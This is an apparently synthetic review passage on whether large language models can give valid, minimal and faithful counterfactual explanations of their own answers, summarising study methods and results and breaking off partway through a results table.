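# Can large language models give reliable counterfactual explanations of long answers and open-ended mathematics?

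## What a counterfactual explanation claims and when it is reliable

A counterfactual explanation states how a question would have had to differ for a model to have answered it differently. The idea became popular for explaining automated decisions such as refused loans. It has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a user can ask one to explain its own answer this way.

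*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) introduces counterfactual explanations with a clinical example. A model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The doctor asks what would have to change for the model to predict low risk. The model replies that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110.

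That reply is a claim about the model, and it can be true even if the model is bad at cardiology. Anyone with access to the model can check it by replacing 135 with 110, asking the original question again, and seeing which answer comes back. This is easy because the answer is one of two words. It is much less clear how to do the check when the answer is an essay or a mathematical proof.

### The nearest input with a different answer

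The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to give people useful information about a decision without exposing how the system works internally. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. In general, the explanation is that the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the explanation changes the values as little as possible, so that it describes what philosophers call the closest possible world with the other outcome.

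Write f(x) for the model's output on input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The counterfactual is then

x′ = arg min d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

which picks, from all the inputs that get a different output, the one nearest to the original. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, state it in this form for language models. Wachter and colleagues aim at a chosen target output y′ and let a computer search for the x′ that minimises

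λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises distance from the target output y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance d can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. For one student, with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, the prediction was slightly above the mean, and they asked what would bring it down to the mean. With plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled each variable by its spread, the figures were 3.0 and 34. Changing the distance thus turned an explanation mainly about grades into one mainly about the exam, for the same network and student.

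Two of their warnings also apply to language models. First, the nearest input with a different output may be meaningless. In image recognition, for example, barely visible changes can flip a label. Second, a single counterfactual shows only some of what a decision depends on. An explanation that changes an applicant's race shows that race mattered, but race may still have mattered if the explanation leaves it unchanged.

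With a language model, researchers usually ask the model to propose x′ instead of searching for it, and the result is called a self-generated counterfactual. In earlier work, a separate program often wrote the counterfactuals. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that there was little reason to think such texts represented the model they were supposed to explain. A model that explains itself uses the same learned parameters to answer and to explain, so it could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

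### Three things one can ask for

The most direct way to request a counterfactual explanation is to ask the model for an edited input. Madsen and colleagues give the language model Llama 2 a résumé and ask whether the candidate suits a senior software job. The model answers no. They then ask it to edit at most five words of the résumé so that the answer would be yes, and it replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. When they ask the original question about the edited résumé in a second session, the model answers yes.

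A user can also supply the edit and ask only for a yes/no prediction of whether it would change the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Google's Gemma-3-27B, explaining a script, stated that the call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, and the user asks whether the model's description would change if they were named `a` and `b`. The correct prediction is yes, because the error appeared in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones. The share of repeated answers with a given property, here the error, is called the behaviour rate.

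The loosest request is for a free explanation of why the model gave that range. A good reply would be that the names misled the model and that it did not trace the arithmetic. Such a reply need not contain an edit, but it implies predictions about many edits. Neutral names should remove the error, and other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", should preserve it.

One can check an edited input by giving it back to the model. A yes/no prediction is nearly as easy to check, but a model that guesses will be right some of the time, so one needs a long series of predictions to judge its reliability. A free-form explanation is harder to check because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so one cannot compare the explanation with them directly. One can instead measure the explanation's simulatability, meaning how well it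 lets an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole test on this principle.

### Valid, minimal, plausible, faithful

Four terms recur in this literature, and an explanation can easily satisfy one without satisfying the others. An edit is *valid* if the model, given the edited input in a fresh conversation, produces the predicted answer. It is *minimal* if it is no larger than necessary. The other two terms apply to all explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the reasoning process that led to the output.

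To see the difference, suppose the doctor tries the model on every possible record and finds that it goes by blood pressure alone: "low" at 124 or below, "high" above that. The model's own suggestion of 110 is then valid but not minimal, and a doctor who takes 110 for the dividing line is 14 points off. Other replies would fare differently:

- "If he were a 25-year-old woman with a pressure of 90." This is valid and nothing else. It changes three things where a smaller change to one would do, and no doctor would accept it as the reason for the first prediction.
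- "If his cholesterol were normal." This is plausible and nothing else. The doctor nods, runs the edited record, and gets "high" again.
- "Any pressure over 124 counts as high risk, and I ignore the rest." This is a perfectly faithful account of this odd model. A cardiologist would find it hard to believe, and it offers no edited record that could be valid or minimal.

A minimal edit must also be valid, because the definition of minimality only compares edits that change the output. Going from 135 to 134 is a small edit, but it is not a minimal counterfactual because the answer stays "high". An edit can be both valid and minimal and still be useless. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output. Such an edit meets both conditions but tells the doctor almost nothing about how the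 model weighs a patient's condition.

Minimality is also the harder of the two to measure, because showing that an edit is the smallest that works requires showing that every smaller one fails. Mayne and colleagues (2025) did this by building tables of fewer than 2,000 possible inputs each and running the model on all of them. Nobody can test every possible input for free text, so Kalyvas and colleagues report only how close each edit stays to the original and state that they do not claim to have found the global minimum.

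Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Madsen and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues both call a counterfactual faithful when it flips the answer, which is the definition of validity. The problem is that the example of the 25-year-old woman then counts as a faithful explanation. A failed flip is better evidence than a successful one because it shows that the model wrongly predicted that its answer would change. Even so, Madsen and colleagues caution that a failure under one wording does not show that the model would fail under another.

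Faithfulness in the stricter sense cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, explains that nobody can observe the decision process, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility instead, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be faithful in every case, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

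A user can rely on a single counterfactual once someone has run the edit it describes, but only for that edit. Trusting a model's explanations without running them requires a record of valid edits across many questions and many ways of asking. Madsen and colleagues therefore test six prompt patterns, and they consider it a significant problem if even one yields unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users will not know which wording to avoid.

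### Running the edited question

The re-run has to be in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the model may give the opposite answer only because the user has just asked for it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran their tests with and without the earlier conversation in the context to see how much this matters.

Randomness in a model's answers also complicates the test. A language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the model behaves at least approximately as a function, giving the same answer whenever it gets the same question. Above 0, its answers can vary between runs. Suppose a model answers "high" in six runs out of ten and "low" in four. If its first answer is "high", a rerun on the *unchanged*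 record will contradict it four times in ten, and a careless tester would attribute those flips to the edit.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, works out what a counterfactual means in that setting. If the model received x and gave y, the answers it might have given to x* follow the distribution

P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*).

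The answers a model would have given to an edited question have the same distribution as the answers it gives when actually asked that question, so it is enough to run the edited question repeatedly. Other researchers have proposed a more demanding notion of counterfactuals that requires access to the model's sampling procedure and favours answers close to the original. Beckers replies that this bias is unhelpful for explanation, where the goal is to find a small change in the question that changes the answer a lot. On this view, the method of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues is sound only for deterministic models, and the remedy is to ask whether the edit makes a different answer sufficiently probable.

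Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each run at a positive temperature produces a new chain, which is another reason the answer may vary regardless of the edit. The chain normally lists steps towards the answer but not what would have changed it, although people sometimes read it as an explanation.

### From a label to an essay or a proof

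When the answer is a label, the final step is to compare two words. If one is "high" and the other is "low", the edit is valid. This comparison requires no medical knowledge, so a program can do it thousands of times.

When a model is asked for a two-page essay, almost any edit to the question satisfies the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x). At a positive temperature even the unedited question satisfies it, since two runs hardly ever produce the same two pages. Taken literally, the definition then makes every edit valid and the empty edit minimal. Repeated sampling does not solve this problem. Beckers notes that it is feasible to estimate the distribution of answers from repeated runs for multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions and problems with whole-number answers, but not when there are very many possible outputs.

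Someone therefore has to decide which differences are worth explaining. Karvonen and colleagues describe one worth explaining, in which a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline when the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted" but kept it a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". They also mention stories whose protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They filter such cases out of their evaluation because they see no property of the model from which a reader could predict them.

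The test works again if we choose a property, such as "the story is a comedy", and compare the behaviour rate before and after the edit. The result then depends on which property we choose and on who decides whether an answer has it. When there are many long answers, this is usually decided by a judge model, a second language model that reads each answer and can be wrong. The request also becomes vaguer, because an essay has no single alternative in the way that "high" has "low". A model asked what would have made it write a different essay could name almost anything.

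If a hypothesis is removed from a theorem, the mathematics requires any competent model to write a different proof or report that the statement no longer holds. A reader who wants to know why a particular model chose induction, or why it went wrong in the fourth step, needs a much more specific description of how the output would change. Two proofs may also have almost no sentences in common and still contain the same argument.

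Most published studies cover only short answers, and several researchers acknowledge this as a limitation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used only labels and whole numbers because the validity of open-ended answers is difficult to judge automatically and would require human annotators. In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help observers predict which of two options a model will choose. They call the extension to free text "an open problem" and cite an earlier attempt at it, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues also studied only classification, the sorting of texts under fixed labels, and wrote that this limits how far their results apply to open-ended generation. Karvonen and colleagues (August 2026) go furthest beyond these limits. They start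 from real user conversations, with answers of any length, and judge each answer only by whether it shows one chosen behaviour.

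## Asking for a counterfactual and testing it on short answers

Most tests of self-generated counterfactuals follow the same three steps. The tester first asks the model a question and records its answer. The tester then names a different answer and asks the model to edit the question so that it would have given that answer instead. Finally, the tester gives the model the edited question in a new conversation and checks whether it gives the named answer. Madsen and colleagues introduced the procedure with tests like the résumé example, and later studies have mostly changed the questions, the wording and the scoring.

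Kalyvas and colleagues show one full round with a film review. The model classifies "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. A new prompt gives the model this label and asks for minimal changes that would make the text positive. The model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit is valid because the model classifies the new sentence as positive when shown it without the original. But the edit replaces nearly everything the reviewer wrote and would change any competent reader's verdict, so a user learns very little from it about this particular model.

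The tester has to name the target answer in advance. Otherwise, the model could produce an edit that leads to whichever other answer is easiest to reach. With two labels, there is only one possible target. But if an exam question has five options, an edit meant to lead to option A fails if it leads to option D, even though the answer changed.

### Why the re-run needs a new conversation

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predict people's incomes from descriptions and then edit the descriptions. When tested in a fresh conversation, 67% of the edits were valid, compared with 99% when the earlier turns stayed in the context. Leaving those turns in would therefore have hidden most of the failures.

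The 99% figure measures consistency within a conversation, because the model can see which answer the user has just asked for. A loan officer who relies on a counterfactual will usually see the edited case later, as a new application, so the relevant figure is 67%.

Earlier turns are less of a problem while the model is writing the edit. In one of their prompts, Kalyvas and colleagues kept the original answer and the request for an edit in a single conversation. This prompt had the highest flip rate in 12 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over all 20, it flipped 65% of answers, compared with 62% when the request came in a separate prompt. Using a single conversation is fair, since a user who wants an explanation normally asks for it in the conversation where the answer appeared.

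### Larger models flip their answers more often

The 70-billion-parameter Llama produced valid edits more often than the 8-billion one on every dataset that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used. Kalyvas and colleagues studied model size more systematically, with ten models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from two openly available families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another.

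The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always flips its answer more often than a smaller one. In a regression that controlled for dataset, model family and prompt, the flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points for each doubling in size (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).

That average is a poor guide to bigger models. With the plain request on film reviews, the Llama models flipped 3% of their answers at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. Nearly all of the improvement came among models that are small by current standards. The step from 8 to 70 billion is more than three doublings, which would have added about 37 points at the average rate but added only two and a half.

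The 1-billion-parameter Llama, one of the smallest models, rewrote about half of each review, judged by edit distance, but almost never changed its own answer. The rewritten reviews may not have clearly expressed the opposite opinion, or the model may not have recognised that opinion when it read them. The flip rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Both concern skill at the task, which is a general problem with flip rates. A model that can write and recognise an obviously positive review will pass the film-review test without any self-knowledge. The prompt specifies a text that "the classifier" would call positive and doesn't mention the model's own behaviour. General competence would also produce the size trend, which Kalyvas and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at finding the evidence behind their own predictions.

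They do offer a second measurement in support of their reading, the share of a model's changes that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as justifying the label. From the smallest model to the largest, this share rose from 33% to 50% for Llama on film reviews, and from 30% to 59% for Qwen. Even the largest models made 40 to 50% of their changes elsewhere. A model also scores higher on this measure when its changes match people's judgment of what matters in a review, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

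Another version of the prompt asks for reasons first. The model lists the words that caused its answer and then edits only those words. For the film review above, it lists "dull, predictable, failed, engage" and produces a sentence that keeps more of the original. These edits were the closest to the human annotations in 15 of the 20 combinations, and the closest to the original text in 15. With Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of changes on human-marked evidence rose from about 42% to 60%, but the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%.

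Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons first lowers the flip rate, but their full results only partly support this. The rate fell for every Qwen model with at least 14 billion parameters on both tasks, but rose from 80% to 93.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on film reviews. Across all 20 combinations, it averaged 63%, one percentage point above the plain request and two below the version with the conversation in view. A safer conclusion is that resemblance to human reasons poorly predicts whether an edit will work.

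### Measuring how far an edit overshoots

If a competent outsider could write a valid edit, a model's ability to write one is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The smallest valid edit is much harder for an outsider to guess, because it depends on exactly where the model changes its answer. Mayne and colleagues (2025) based their test on this difference.

They used three prediction tasks with very few facts per case:

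- Income: does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so 1,920 possible people.
- House prices: does a house cost more than $1,500,000, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors? There are 1,600 possible houses.
- Heart disease: does a patient have it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol? There are 1,936 possible patients.

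Every model answered the question for every possible case, so the third step of the procedure only required looking up the model's existing answer for the edited case. The complete set of answers also made it possible to find the nearest case with the other answer.

To compare edits, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance. For each feature, divide the size of the change by the full range of that feature, then take the average over the p features:

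d(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The distance is 0 for identical cases and 1 for cases at opposite extremes on every feature. An edit's *excess distance* is its distance from the original minus that of the nearest case that gets the other answer. An *exact match* is an edit that produces that nearest case, or one tied with it.

Mayne and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade and whose income the model puts below $50,000. One edit makes the person 35, with a bachelor's degree. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the 30-year change is 38% of the range. The degree is 12 steps up a 23-step education scale, or 52%, and the average of the two gives a distance of 0.45. Another edit makes the person 55 and leaves the schooling unchanged, for a distance of 0.06. Suppose the nearest person whom the model puts above $50,000 is at a distance of 0.30. The first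 edit is then valid, with an excess distance of 0.15, while the second is invalid because the model puts nobody that close to the original above $50,000.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, both from April 2025. Each model received two kinds of request. The free request asked the model to revise the case so that its own answer would have been the other one. The request for the smallest edit added that the revision should fall just past the model's "internal decision boundary", the line between cases that get one answer and cases that get the other, and it explained how to compute Gower's distance. Their results, averaged over the seven models, were as follows.

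| Task | Request | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Free | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Free | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Free | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

Free requests nearly always produced valid edits, but on two of the three tasks these overshot by more than a third of the data's full range. The models often chose extreme values. When asked for a house that it would price above $1,500,000, o3 returned the largest one available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone would call this house expensive, so we learn little from it about o3 in particular. Choosing an extreme is the safest strategy for a model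 that does not know where its answer changes, so a model can reach 100% validity without knowing the boundary at all.

When asked for the smallest edit, the models erred in the opposite direction, typically moving a feature too little to reach the boundary. The few valid edits were very close to minimal, and slightly more than half were exact matches. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always takes one small step will succeed whenever the original case lies next to the boundary, where that step is also the smallest edit.

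Some models found the smallest edit less often when they were asked for it. On the income task, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, found the smallest edit for 19.7% of people when it wasn't specifically asked for it, and for 4.2% when it was.

More capable models did not consistently do better. On the income task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity, 67%, when asked for the smallest edit. Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B reached 50%, about the same as o3, while both DeepSeek reasoning models were near 10%. On the house price task, o3 was clearly ahead, but its validity was only 40%.

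Two differences probably explain why model size had a strong effect in Kalyvas and colleagues' study but not in the tabular test. The smallest model in the tabular test has 27 billion parameters, and on film reviews, most of the gains from size came by 8 billion. Small edits can also be more emphatic in a review, where swapping "dull" for "engaging" changes one word and reverses the opinion. No similarly emphatic small change exists for a house of 8,000 square feet, so the model has to estimate, at least roughly, the area at which its own answer would change.

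### Why requests for the smallest edit fail

Mayne and colleagues checked whether their own choices had produced the result. They replaced Gower's distance with three other measures, one based on similarity of meaning, and tested Llama 3.3 70B with each. When the model was asked for the smallest edit, 12 or 13% of its edits were valid under each measure. They also had o3 write twenty wordings of each request, but no wording produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Finally, they repeated the main experiment at temperature 1 and found the same trade-off.

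Some edits might fail because the model has no stable boundary between its answers. If its answer for a given person depends on the question's wording, an edit may be correct under one wording and wrong under another. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and put all of them to Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1. The answers were stable except in a narrow band along the boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. An unstable boundary can therefore explain at most about 9% of the failures for this model and task.

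The models might also have failed because they are bad at the arithmetic. In a separate test, each model received a house and four alternatives and had to pick the nearest by Gower's distance. Guessing would give 25%. Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 scored between 58% and 72%, so calculation errors may well have contributed to their failures. The DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, but all three still failed to produce a valid smallest edit most of the time, so arithmetic cannot explain their failures.

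That leaves the possibility that the models do not or cannot predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote for the house-price task. The model compared distances carefully, but it reasoned about the housing market, such as whether more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and never tried to predict its own answer for the revised house. In several places it wrote as if another model had made the original prediction.

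A model's reasoning text may not show everything the model does, so the absence of a prediction from the text is weak evidence by itself. The natural next step is to tell the model to make the prediction. Mayne and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a six-step plan: propose a revised house, imagine seeing it in a new conversation, predict the answer, move closer to the original house or further from it depending on the prediction, repeat this for at least five houses, and choose the nearest one that works. They also told the model that a separate copy of itself would judge the result.

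The model followed the plan, and validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, or about 30 more valid edits on a dataset of 1,600 houses. The mean excess distance rose slightly, from 0.025 to 0.033. One of the texts describes cutting the area of a very large house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, identifies area as a significant factor, and concludes that the cut might be enough to bring the price below $1,500,000. This reasoning makes a prediction about the house but does not draw on how the model has answered such questions before.

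This rules out the most charitable explanation, that the model could predict its own answers but did not try to. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the inability is permanent, and point out that the usual forms of training never reward a model for predicting its own answers in a separate conversation. The experiment with the six-step plan covers only one model and one task, and their remark that the model's predictions about itself were often wrong is based on reading examples rather than counting errors.

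### Generating several edits and keeping the ones that work

A user who mainly wants a true statement about the model can work around low validity by sampling several counterfactuals at a high temperature and checking each one. Randl proposed this method in *Mind the Gap* (2025), which found that self-generated counterfactuals do not always change the model's prediction. The method includes a formula that estimates how many tries a valid explanation will take. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

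Trying repeatedly can make a valid edit likely even when most single tries fail. If each edit is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n edits is valid is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.2, roughly the average for smallest edits on the house-price task, 14 tries give a 96% chance. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a model proposes the same overly small edit every time, all 14 tries will fail, which is presumably why the sampling needs a high temperature.

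An edit found this way is as good as any other valid edit, and the tester can keep the smallest of those that pass. But the knowledge about the model comes from the check. Checking edits written by a different model would give the same guarantee, so success with this method is no evidence that a model understands its own behaviour. The method also needs a quick and reliable way to decide whether the answer has changed, which short answers provide.

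### Harder questions and newer models

When questions have more than two possible answers and describe more realistic cases, validity can be low even without comparing edits to the true smallest edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized models on 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. After a model answered, the testers asked it to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would lead to the first of the other options. An edit counted as valid only if the answer changed to that option and a judge model found the edit plausible and limited in scope.

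Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) passed. Google's MedGemma 27B, which has specialised medical training, had a pass rate of 63.3%, while the other five models together had a rate of about 18%. In one successful attempt, MedGemma had to edit a question about the loading dose of heparin for a 50 kg patient so that the answer changed from 1,500 units (60 × 50 × 0.5) to 3,000. It doubled the patient's weight and then answered 3,000. In a case of suspected bowel disease, GPT-4o mini tried to change its answer about the most specific biopsy finding by changing the 24-year-old patient from a man to a woman. The judge rated the edit fully plausible, but the answer stayed the same.

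The 25% is not comparable with the 97% for free requests in the tabular tests, because Deb Purkayastha and colleagues rejected edits that changed several details at once, and such large changes were what made free requests succeed in the tabular tests. The target was also the first option on the list that differed from the model's answer, and some questions may have no small, realistic change that leads to it. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 edits, including its own, and no clinician reviewed the verdicts. The heparin example also shows how closely this test is tied to medical knowledge. MedGemma needed to know how to calculate a dose and, given that it calculates correctly, did not need to know anything more about itself.

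In a broader test, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) ranks 18 recent models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. The examples come from school mathematics, programming, possibly harmful requests and questions about social stereotypes. The models examined include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. One kind of question is the three-step test, in which the model edits a prompt so that, for example, it would refuse a request it now accepts, and the testers run the edited prompt. Another only asks the model to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit will change the answer.

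Zeng and colleagues report each result as a *skill score*, which is the model's score minus the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual example. If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, the rule "always say no" is right 95% of the time, so a model that matches it has a skill of 0 and a perfect predictor would reach only 0.05. The best average over the nine kinds of question was 0.147, by DeepSeek-V3.1. The ranking on individual kinds did not follow general ability. On yes/no predictions, for example, several smaller models did better against their own baselines than stronger ones.

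In one respect, 0.147 overstates the models' skill. The simple rule scores 0 on the task of writing an edit, so every valid edit counts fully as skill, even one that any outsider could have written. For the models that Zeng and colleagues ran on their own machines, much of the average came from this task and one other with a baseline of 0. Models are prompted to make the smallest possible edits, but the score depends only on whether the answer changes. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether models from 2026 still face the trade-off between validity and minimality that Mayne and colleagues found in models from 2025.

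The ranking is also somewhat noisy. To limit costs, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once for the ranking. They requested temperature 0, but the interfaces for Anthropic's models and OpenAI's reasoning models impose temperature 1 when the model reasons before answering. With only one run before an edit and one after, a chance change in the answer can look like an effect of the edit. Llama 3.1 8B's average skill barely changed when they varied the temperature and number of runs, which is reassuring for that model but less so for the models whose temperature they could not set.

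The evidence for some of the individual failures comes from repeated runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a short function that returns the largest element of a list. Two of its five programs used an explicit loop, and the other three called a built-in function. Zeng and colleagues then added an instruction to introduce three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, and all five new programs used a loop. When asked whether the added line would change whether it used a loop, the model answered no. It correctly explained that the instruction does not require any loops, but wrongly predicted that it would probably keep the built-in function and assign the variables as dummies.

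## Testing an explanation by what it lets others predict

A free-form explanation, such as "the patient's blood pressure is high", doesn't include an edited question that testers can give the model, so they measure its simulatability instead. An observer, either a person or another language model, reads the explanation and predicts how the model will answer a related question. The testers then ask the model that question and compare its answer with the prediction.

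*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-form explanations by language models. In its simplest example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. Penguins can't, but the reader is predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one. If the model answers "no" for penguins, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

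An explanation can lead readers to predict a model's other answers wrongly even if everything in it is true. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork and a BLT contains bacon. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no.

### Precision and generality

For a related question x′, write h(x′) for the answer that the observer infers from the explanation and o(x′) for the answer that the model gives. An explanation about birds supports no inference about submarines, so Chen and colleagues drop questions on which the observer can infer nothing. Call the remaining set C\*. The explanation's *precision* is the share of these questions on which the observer is right:

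precision = (1/|C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where the sum runs over C\* and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the observer infers "yes" for sparrows, robins, penguins and ostriches, and the model answers "yes" only for the first two. The precision is then 0.5.

A model could score well on precision by explaining very little. For example, "Eagles can fly" supports safe predictions only about eagles. Chen and colleagues therefore use a second measure, *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C\*. Similarity can be, for instance, the share of words two questions have in common. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it bears on a wider range of questions. They found practically no correlation between precision and generality, so an explanation that covers many questions is not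 especially likely to be right about them.

People disagree about what follows from an explanation. For example, they may disagree about whether a model's comparison of monkey and human lifespans helps to predict its answer on whether turtles outlive sharks. Chen and colleagues told their observers to infer only what the explanation logically implies, and to fill gaps with their own knowledge. This makes the task clearer but introduces an error. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer "no" for pigs. An observer who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict "yes", so the test counts a failure even though the model followed its explanation.

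On yes/no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written after it. Raters' judgments of how convincing an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01 to 0.02), although the raters agreed moderately with one another (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations any more accurate about the model.

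### Subtracting what the observer already knew

A precision of 80% is hard to judge, because the explanations contributed nothing if observers would have reached 80% without them. Someone who knows only that a model answered "yes" about eagles will guess "yes" about sparrows, and will usually be right. An observer who knows the subject can also predict many of a competent model's answers by working out the correct ones.

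Chen and colleagues included one control, in which they forced the model to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the test can detect a very bad explanation. But an argument for the rejected answer misleads the observer, so this control does not show how well an observer would do with no explanation.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) have the observer predict twice. Let A₀ be the observer's accuracy after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and A₁ the accuracy after also seeing the explanation. The simplest measure of the explanation's value is A₁ − A₀. But an observer who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, while one who starts at 60% can gain 40. Dividing by the largest possible gain, 1 − A₀, gives the *normalized simulatability gain*:

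NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, or 0.33, so the explanation has removed a third of the observer's errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the observer would have done better without the explanation.

The score measures net improvement. An explanation that corrects 15 wrong predictions and spoils 5 right ones takes the observer from 70 correct predictions to 80 and scores 0.33, the same as one that corrects 10 and spoils none. The score is also unstable when A₀ is close to 1, because a few predictions either way then change it a lot.

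### How much the explanations helped

The experiment covered 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six are tables of records, from which the model must predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee will leave, and whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers.

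For the six tables, Mayne and colleagues took the related questions from real records in each table that differed from the original in at most two features, rather than writing the questions themselves. Automatic edits often produce impossible cases. One earlier method they tried produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Five language models served as observers and were told to predict the target model's answer even when they disagreed with it.

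Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 target models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, and all other figures are averages over the observers.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
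|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
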